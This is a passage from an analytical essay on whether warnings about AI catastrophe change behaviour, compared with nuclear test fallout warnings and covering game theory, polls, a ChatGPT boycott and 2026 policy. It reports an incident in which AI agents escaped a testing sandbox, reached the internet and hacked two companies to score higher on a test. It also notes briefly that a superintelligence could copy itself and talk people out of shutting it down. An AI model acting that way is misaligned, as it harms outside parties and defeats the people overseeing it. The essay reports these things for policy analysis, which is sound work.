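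Pauling has a similar claim to credit. When he received the Nobel Peace Prize in December 1963, the chairman of the prize committee, Gunnar Jahn, asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have come so soon without a scientist like Pauling (quoted in Abrams 2000, *Linus Pauling*). But Jahn was explaining why the committee had chosen Pauling, so he had little reason to play down the campaign's influence. EBSCO says more cautiously that the scientists' campaign contributed to the negotiations.

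Knowledge of fallout was not enough by itself to stop testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, more than three years after Pauling delivered his petition, and the United States soon followed. The next 16 months included some of the heaviest testing in history. Many Americans who disliked fallout still wanted their country to test if the Soviet Union did.

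The Cuban missile crisis gave both leaders a strong reason to reduce the tension between them, and it may explain why they reached an agreement in 1963. But the idea for the agreement came before the crisis. In August 1962, two months earlier, the United States and Britain had proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The crisis probably changed Soviet policy more than American policy.

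Verification largely decided what the treaty covered. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away, partly by the radioactive debris it left in the air. A Harvard biologist who signed Pauling's petition said that any breach of a ban "could be readily observed", according to *University Professors Sign Petition Seeking End*, a student newspaper report. This was too optimistic about underground tests, which could look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The two sides avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

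The effect of the fallout warnings is hard to isolate. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout, as one would expect if public health was the main concern, but those tests were also the easiest to detect.

The treaty also suited the three governments because they had already learned a great deal from open-air tests and could keep improving their weapons underground, which would be harder for a country trying to build its first bomb. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he gave four reasons for it: reducing tension, ending the danger from fallout, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting the arms race. He admitted that the number of children who would get bone cancer or leukaemia might seem statistically small, but said that the loss of even one life should concern everyone.

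The warnings probably had their clearest effect on ratification. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and a Harris poll in September 1963 found that about 80% of Americans supported the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Fear of fallout gave voters a personal reason to care about an agreement that was otherwise about military strategy, and supporting it required almost nothing of them. It also helped that only three governments carried out nearly all the tests, and each could see whether the others were keeping their promise. They were close to the kind of small group that Olson thought could cooperate.

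### What the treaty left

None of the three governments tested a weapon in the atmosphere again. They had already stopped by the end of 1962, so the treaty mainly kept them from restarting, which the informal pause of 1958 had failed to do. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and had dropped to less than a twentieth of that level by 2000. People did not have to change their diets or build anything to get this protection.

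France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, though their tests released much less fallout than the earlier American and Soviet tests. Underground testing continued for decades, and about three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests ever carried out were underground.

Szasz's idea may apply better to the treaty than to the shelters. Once the tests no longer put strontium-90 in children's milk, most people lost their personal reason to object, even though the weapons remained and were still improving. Governments did not agree on the text of a complete test ban until 1996, and that treaty has never come into force.

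## Is an AI catastrophe a personal or a collective harm?

Only a few governments could stop the fallout from nuclear tests, but many more people influence how AI develops. Companies build it, their employees do the research, customers pay for it, and governments decide whether to restrain or encourage it. A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore reaches people with very different amounts of power to prevent one.

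The warning mostly concerns systems more capable than today's. Developers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as people, and perhaps superintelligence, which would be far more capable than anybody. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain the fear of losing control of a superintelligence, which might pursue goals nobody meant to give it and harm people without hostility, for example by using up resources they need. People might also use powerful AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, for instance by designing a disease.

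The argument that this is a collective harm has four premises:

1. One user who stops using AI does not measurably lower the risk.
2. Nobody can buy a private shelter from the catastrophe.
3. The benefits of using or building AI are private and immediate.
4. A developer that pauses alone bears the cost while its rivals continue.

If these are true, the warning is about collective harm, and information alone should change little.

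AI differs from many other hazards in that people have nowhere to shelter from it. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, James Miller, an economist who usually favours free markets, writes that people who live near a noisy bakery can bargain with the baker or move house. Nobody can move away from a harm that covers the planet. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet and talk people out of switching it off, so a basement would be even less use than it was against nuclear war. Shelter is more plausible in cases of deliberate misuse, since a family that heard early about an engineered disease might be able to isolate itself for a while.

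The disadvantage of pausing alone is also easy to see. When thousands of people signed a letter in 2023 asking AI developers to pause, Juvshik pointed out in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* that companies that ignored the letter could get ahead and free ride on everyone else's caution.

### What stopping costs

To apply the decision model to AI, suppose scientists warn that AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody unless developers change course. Suppose also that someone would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, which means they value their own survival at about $10 million. If the warning is true, eliminating the danger is worth about $1 million to them.

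Suppose also that a billion people pay to use AI and that each contributes equally to the danger by doing so. A user who quits loses $2,000 worth of help over the next few years and removes a billionth of the danger, which is worth a tenth of a cent to them.

An AI researcher might earn $200,000 less over the same period by leaving for another job. If one researcher's work accounts for a hundred-thousandth of the danger, and the company hires a replacement who is 90% as productive, leaving removes a millionth of the danger, which is worth $1 to the researcher. Miller argues that for this reason even somebody who expects AI to kill everyone can justify staying. If the replacement is less careful, leaving could increase the danger.

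Now suppose there are five equal companies, each worth $1 trillion. One that pauses alone loses half its value as customers and investors move to its rivals. At best, it cuts the danger by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. If its owners care only about the company's value, that reduction is worth $20 billion to them, but the pause costs them $500 billion.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the American government believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about its own survival will then build the superintelligence, even though this endangers everyone.

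| Decision maker | Gain from stopping alone | Cost of stopping alone | Gain if everyone stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $0.001 | $2,000 | $1 million |
| Employee | $1 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Company | $20 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| State | Avoids a 10% danger | Accepts a 20% danger | Avoids both |

The last column assumes that the danger disappears if everyone stops. A company would then lose no ground to its rivals. If its only cost were $50 billion from the delay, it would gain from a common rule as long as it thought the warning was more than 50% likely to be true. The threshold would be 20% for a researcher and 0.2% for a user. A real rule would probably remove less of the danger, but users might also lose less, since they could keep the AI they already had.

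If one user's decision to quit is worth a tenth of a cent to each of 8 billion people, it is worth $8 million in total. A user who is sure of the warning should quit if a stranger's gain counts for even 0.025% as much as their own, compared with 30% for the driver in the smog example. So ordinary selfishness doesn't fully explain why people who believe the warning keep using AI.

AI subscribers may think that quitting would make no difference, and they may be nearly right. Developers spend investors' money in the hope of future profits, and one lost subscription is unlikely to change their plans. People's concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people in danger. Miller, borrowing from Adam Smith, asks students to imagine cutting off the tip of a finger while watching news of a distant earthquake that has killed 100,000 people. The students admit that if they then rang their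 mother in distress, they would tell her about the finger.

### Why companies and governments may do too little

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave an early account of the companies' problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believed that many AI companies would like to develop AI about as safely as is best for society, but that competition puts any one company that does so at a disadvantage.

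A race to the bottom can start when one company saves time by testing its products less. Its rivals then test less too, to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually race like this. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that customers, courts and regulators make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

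Askell and colleagues expect pressure from customers, regulators and lawsuits to be weaker for AI than for other products. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, and much of the harm might fall on people who never bought it. Regulators may also struggle to judge its safety. A company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to worry about a catastrophe. The argument assumes that coming first brings a real advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit is uncertain, because followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

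In a 2025 Oxford report, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to countries. A public good is something that everybody can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. A developer pays for its own safety measures but can't capture all their benefits, and each company or country is tempted to free ride on the rest. Countries may also hesitate to share safety research because some of it makes AI more capable too. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety as everyone's responsibility could make the leading developers and states less accountable. The worry is reasonable, since those developers and states can do far more about the danger than anyone else.

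Governments have their own reasons to neglect the problem. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, lists several. People who are not yet born can't vote, sue or buy insurance. Markets reward a more capable product more than a safeguard that helps competitors. The probabilities are hard to estimate because there is no record of past extinctions. A government that prevents a catastrophe has nothing to show voters, and each voter gains almost nothing by studying the danger.

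Leigh thinks that even selfish people should want their governments to do much more to reduce the risk from AI. He cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which people who care nothing for future generations should still be willing to spend over 8% of national income a year on this. That figure depends on rough guesses about how large the risk is and how far spending would reduce it.

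### The leaders would die too

An AI catastrophe is partly a personal harm for the head of an AI company, who wants to live as much as anybody else and can do far more than a user to reduce the danger. In the company example, one company pausing by itself cut the danger by two percentage points. That reduction is worth $200,000 to a chief executive who values their own life at $10 million, and $20 million to one who values it at $1 billion. They might lose more than that by pausing, but the calculation changes if their rivals pause too.

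*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, describes a simple version of this choice. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If neither builds one, both get 0. If only one builds, it wins the race. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner then either keeps control of its superintelligence or causes a catastrophe for both.

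To put numbers on this, let winning be worth 10, losing to the rival −10 and a catastrophe −90. The tables show A's average result, and B faces the same choice. If both believe that a catastrophe is only 1% likely, the results are:

| 1% danger | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | −10.8 |
| A builds | 9 | −0.9 |

A does better by building, whatever B does. So does B, and they both end up with −0.9 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If both developers instead believe that a catastrophe is 20% likely, the results are:

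| 20% danger | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | −26 |
| A builds | −10 | −18 |

A now does better by stopping if B stops, because winning the race is no longer worth the danger. But if B builds anyway, A still does better by building. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and who each chase a rabbit if they doubt the others. Each developer stops if it is sure the other will.

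The switch happens at 10% in this example because a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad, the switch would happen at 1%. A convincing warning could therefore change what the two developers want to do without changing the technology or the law.

The essay partly replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that a country that stops can't retaliate if its rival builds in secret. Ash concludes that stopping makes sense only if a catastrophe is much more than 50% likely. In the essay's model, a risk below 50% can justify stopping if a catastrophe would be worse than winning would be good, as it very likely would be if it killed everyone.

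The fear of losing still matters, though, because the worse losing would be, the more confident each side must be that the other will stop. In the second table, A should stop if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to stop. If A's payoff from losing to B were −40 instead of −10, that threshold would be 67%.

Katzke and Futerman call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma" and argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence leads to it. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country. But if that is true, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of something that powerful would also threaten the country that built it, and the few people who controlled it might be able to seize power at home. So if the United States and a rival both accept the argument for racing, each should prefer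 that neither races.

This is consistent with their example, in which the United States builds anyway because it expects that China might. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building from 20% to below 10%, the same government would hold back. Katzke and Futerman add that the worse the danger is, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will stop. In the model above, a developer that thought a catastrophe 50% likely should stop if it thought its rival even 12% likely to stop too.

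In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar switch with a different model. They stress that even when both countries would prefer to slow down, a race is stable once it has started, because neither gains by slowing down alone. Leaders could therefore keep racing even if they all believed the warning.

Some leaders may also have a personal reason to build superintelligence. A commenter on the essay notes that it could let people live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Miller, who had a stroke at 57, titled another essay *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*. Someone who expects to die within ten years might accept a risk that a healthy 30-year-old would refuse.

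### Few enough to bargain

Olson thought that small groups could sometimes cooperate without compulsion, and only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Miller suggests letting these companies agree among themselves to slow down, which competition law would normally discourage. He admits that such an agreement could make them too powerful. One of his readers objects that each company would have a strong incentive to break it. Another asks why a chief executive who believed the warning and wanted to survive would keep spending money on more capable AI.

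Both readers have a point, and the answer depends on the details of the bargain. According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, if they all have a lot to gain from it, and if a company would lose little by being the only one to cooperate and gain little by being the only one to cheat. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Such promises could build trust, but only if rivals believe them.

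Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary agreements work better when a government backs them. Askell and colleagues compare a voluntary safety programme for chemical companies with an American nuclear industry body that inspects power stations. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

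Companies that deal with each other for years can also punish cheating, which usually makes cooperation easier. But in Abraham and colleagues' model, the race ends when somebody builds AGI, so punishment may come too late. Cooperation is easier in the model if AGI seems far away and if developing AI more slowly is more profitable in the meantime.

The members of the group may not want the same thing, either. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe one possible outcome in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* where the leading country would rather pause, but the country behind it keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. They also expect a pause to become harder as more countries become able to compete. The same is probably true of companies. If five of them stopped, a sixth could hire their researchers.

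Cheating on a ban on open-air nuclear tests was hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide too, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such systems with less computing power or to spread the work across many sites. The small number of developers makes an agreement more realistic, but someone would still need to check that they keep it.

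### Harm to the people who use AI

Some warnings about AI protect the people who heed them. A family that learns criminals can imitate a relative's voice can agree on a password. A parent who hears that a chatbot has given children dangerous advice can stop their child from using it. These are personal-harm warnings, and there is no obvious reason they would work less well than warnings about household products.

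Such warnings might also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues explain that well-informed customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, which gives companies a reason to improve. Sometimes these improvements help other people too. In 2018, for example, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, and those brakes also protect pedestrians.

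AI may not work like this. A chatbot can be safe for the child who uses it while the company that makes it is developing something dangerous to everybody. Research on making chatbots follow rules reliably might help with both problems, but a customer satisfied with today's product has no particular reason to pay for the safety of a later one.

Personal harms could help more by creating victims who demand rules, as second-hand smoke did. People who have lost money or seen a child harmed have a strong reason to campaign or sue. But they may win rules on fraud or children's products, which wouldn't necessarily restrain the development of superintelligence. These personal harms mean that "AI risk" covers both kinds of warning, but they don't make the catastrophe itself a personal harm.

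### Doubting the danger

The argument so far assumes that people believe the warning, and many don't. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. That is a good reason not to assume that what we can't imagine is unlikely, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. Other sceptics doubt that AI can transform the world so quickly, because even brilliant ideas take time to put into practice.

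Experts also disagree about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Leigh describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance above 10%.

Better evidence would not be enough to make a user quit, since even someone certain of the warning gains only a tenth of a cent by quitting. Disbelief could be the main obstacle for the head of a company or a government, because the prisoner's dilemma became a stag hunt when the danger rose from 1% to 20%. In that case, better evidence might be enough, and institutions would matter less.

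Some people who have the power to stop building AI say they take the danger seriously, so their behavior is one test of whether belief is enough to make people stop. According to the essay on the prisoner's dilemma, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero". All three have continued to build more capable AI. So belief does not seem to be enough, at least at the levels of risk these leaders have reported.

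They may think their own companies are more careful than the rivals that would replace them. That could be true, but it is also convenient for each of them to believe. If it is their real reason for continuing, stronger evidence of danger might not stop them, because they would also need to know that their rivals were stopping.

### Where a warning could act directly

For most people an AI catastrophe is a collective harm, like smog, because one person can't noticeably reduce the danger. The exceptions are the heads of the leading companies and governments, and perhaps a few researchers who would be very hard to replace. Any of them might noticeably reduce the danger alone, so information could change what they do even if no law changes first.

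To get leaders to cooperate in a stag hunt, a warning would have to convince each of them that the danger is real and that the others believe this too. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise common knowledge, which means that both sides know the risk and each knows that the other knows it. A public warning might achieve this better than a secret briefing, because everybody can see who has heard it.

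Even a leader who is convinced of the danger can be replaced, a chief executive by investors and a president by voters. A law binds their successors too, and it can protect a cautious company from less cautious rivals in the same country. An agreement between countries would need inspections. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellite images with whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into AI chips. They think the harder problem is political will. In a democracy, political will depends partly on voters, who can do almost nothing about the danger through what they buy.

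## What warnings about AI have changed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By late 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they were worried about this danger and wanted stricter rules for AI companies. But many more Americans were using AI than in 2023, and there were very few binding rules.

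### What people believe

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30% said American companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

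*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. These answers are a weak test of how much people care, because telling a pollster that a company should be more careful requires no sacrifice.

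It is also hard to show that warnings made people worried. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reviewed polls and internet searches from the years after ChatGPT appeared. It reports that about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had stayed fairly steady despite the 2023 statement and the publicity around it. Few people ever searched for "AI extinction", and hardly anybody searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, but pollsters worded their questions differently, so it may not reflect a real increase.

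Worry about AI does not make it a priority, either. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

People worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them, much as Sjöberg found with other hazards. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 American adults by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. In that survey, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. The gap was smaller in *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Of these, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected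 a negative effect on themselves.

Someone thinking mainly about extinction would have little reason to answer the two questions differently, since they would die along with everybody else. Many people who say they are worried about AI probably have other harms in mind. The three biggest worries in the Clearer Thinking survey were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves.

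Voters who want rules may also doubt that anyone will write good ones. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and the others who had a view split almost evenly between the parties. Voters who want AI slowed down therefore have no obvious way to vote for that.

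### Using AI anyway

Chatbot use grew quickly while warnings about AI were spreading. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from about a third in the summer of 2024. A change in the survey question probably didn't create the increase, because Pew's earlier surveys asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which should have counted anyone who had tried one once. Use might still have grown faster without the warnings.

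Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI and also the most likely to use it. Among those under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society, while 14% expected it to do society good. The shares who used chatbots and who expected harm add up to 114%, so at least 14% of under-30s did both, and the true overlap could be much larger. For adults of all ages, the same two shares add up to 89%, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether any older adults who expect harm use chatbots.

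Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed survey answers the British government collected in 2023 and 2024, which make it possible to compare people's worries with their own behaviour. The table shows how many people in the 2024 survey used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week.

| What people saw as a risk of AI | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
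| Everyone surveyed, whatever their view | 14.7% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Climate impact | 18.7% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| Mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 22.2% |
| Data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% | 15.0% |
| Loss of human agency | 10.6% | 15.9% | 13.2% |

People who worried about jobs or about humans losing agency used AI a little less than average, while people who worried about the climate or mental health used it more. Age may explain some of this, since the figures in the table are not adjusted for it. About 31% of people aged 25 to 34 used AI weekly, compared with 5% of those aged 75 or over.

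Stephany and Duszynski suggest that women use AI less partly because they take its harms to society more seriously. Their figures only partly support this. Women who worried about mental health used AI about as much as other women, and women who worried about the climate used it more. Among people with either worry, the gap between the sexes is wide mainly because the men used AI so much. The survey also didn't follow the same people over time, so it can't show whether a worry changed anybody's behaviour. Some people may have started to worry about AI because they used it.

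Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use AI about five possible reasons, but harm to society was not one of them, so the survey could not show how many people avoid AI for the sake of others. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of non-users, and many also mentioned privacy and wrong answers.

### The QuitGPT boycott

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT. It gained momentum after Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its AI, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the military within hours. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the campaigners feared mass surveillance and weapons that could kill without human oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the agreement did not permit domestic mass surveillance. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes other complaints,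 including some about a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and about spending against politicians who try to regulate AI.

The campaigners were therefore warning about collective harm, but not about extinction. They also asked for a fairly small sacrifice. They recommended other chatbots, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, so people could join the boycott and still use AI for their work. As with aerosol sprays, a good substitute made it easier for people to act on their principles.

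Many people acted at first. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. But a large percentage increase in deletions can involve a small share of users. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday, but by the end of the weekend the number was only about 2% lower than a week earlier.

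IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reports that by 5 March the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants, while ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. Even if every participant had stopped using it, ChatGPT would have lost about one in 600 of its weekly users. Farrant notes that the campaign's count also included people who had only shared a message or signed up on its website.

Some of the change lasted for at least a few weeks. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that deletions of ChatGPT were 413% higher in March than a year before, and 132% higher in April. ChatGPT had more users than a year earlier, so some increase was likely anyway. Claude seems to have kept most of what it gained. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* reports that Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites rose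 from 0.92% in January to 2.91% in March, then fell to 2.66% in April.

ChatGPT's share of this traffic fell to a record low in April, but ChatGPT had been losing market share to rivals long before the boycott. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Google was also building Gemini into its search engine and phones. The boycott may have sped up the decline a little, but market shares can't show by how much.

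Most people who tried Claude did not give up ChatGPT either. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that ChatGPT users who installed Claude spent an average of 13.5% less time per day in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. The fall was modest, although Apptopia found that people who tried a new chatbot usually increased their time with the old one. In September, OpenAI announced that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, a third more than ChatGPT had at the time of the boycott.

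The boycott may have mattered in other ways. Altman later called the military contract "opportunistic and sloppy", and companies could see that some customers would reward a rival for refusing such a contract. The boycott is some evidence that people will act on a warning about harm to strangers even when no law requires it. But most boycotters seem to have switched from one company building more capable AI to another, so the boycott did little to reduce any danger from the technology itself.

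### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested on 1,063 Americans whether people would do more about an AI catastrophe if campaigners described it better or talked about something else. Several of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules for AI. The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tried to keep them similar in length.

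Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Repeated choices show how the messages rank against each other, and they avoid a common problem with ratings, where some people give everything a high score.

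Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, although one unpopular message lowered the mental health average. Messages about existential risk, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, came last overall. The theme ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth of the six.

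Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why the messages about extinction did badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they take less interest in dangers they can't connect to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the test did not compare them. People might also not have believed the messages, in which case better evidence would help.

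The method can't show whether any message would lead people to act. Participants had to choose a favourite and a worst from each set of four, even if they would have signed every petition or none. The low score for existential risk is therefore compatible with that message persuading nearly everyone or nobody, and so is the high score for jobs. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain, which is a form of self-protection.

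QuitGPT is also hard to reconcile with the ranking, because its main themes were surveillance and weapons, yet it got many people to act, even if all they did was delete an app. The campaign gave people someone to blame, an obvious action to take and a deadline set by events in the news, none of which a one-sentence message can easily provide.

Even so, the history of smoking gives some support to the advice to talk about jobs and children, because people with a personal grievance did much of the campaigning. The searches for "AI regulation" after the reports of suicides fit the same pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for "structural measures" that also reduce the larger risk. They did not test this, and a parent who wants safer chatbots for children may be content with a law that addresses only that.

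### Laws, orders and proposals

Governments and AI leaders produced many more plans in 2026 than right after the 2023 statement, but most of these plans are not binding.

| Act or proposal | Date | Whom it bound by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois | 2025 to early 2026 | AI developers |
| American executive order on testing | June 2026 | No companies, because they take part voluntarily |
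| Export controls on two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Anthropic, for less than three weeks |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter | July 2026 | Nobody |
| Dario Amodei's plan for legislation | November 2026 | Nobody |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposed limits | November 2026 | Nobody |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | November 2026 | Nobody |

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that his company had helped to pass the three state laws. He has an interest in saying so, but he had also warned publicly about catastrophic risks, so he was both giving warnings and working for rules. By then he thought transparency was no longer enough. He compared advanced AI to aeroplanes and wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory tests for risks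 from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that does its own research.

Lawfare, a legal publication, explained in October that President Trump's executive order created a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order also disclaimed any licence requirement. But on 12 June, two days after Axios reported Amodei's call for the government to block dangerous AI, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded that the United States had a licensing system in practice.

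This was the only action in the table that forced a company to withdraw a product from its customers, and the government took it without a new law. But it is unclear how much warnings about catastrophe had to do with it. Governments normally use export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, which suggests that national security was at least part of the reason. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework, so outsiders can't easily find out what officials were worried about.

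The employees' letter has a clearer link to a warning. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of cybersecurity skills, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the company might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

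A week after the disclosure, staff of several rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August, 1,324 people had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The incident probably persuaded some people to sign, though organisers may have started work on the letter earlier.

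The signatories asked for a way to make everyone slow down together. They did not promise to stop work or ask their own employers to stop alone. The decision model predicts that worried employees would behave this way. OpenAI supported the letter. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's statement, which accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", something a company can agree to without changing anything it does today.

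In September, Amodei called for a slowdown himself. Axios later reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. Hearing rivals say this in public should help in a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating, but only if the others do too. But none of them stopped developing more capable AI as a result.

In November, Amodei set out a plan for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.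 His suspicion has some basis, because large companies can afford safety tests more easily than small ones, but a power to block training would mainly restrict the companies with the most advanced models.

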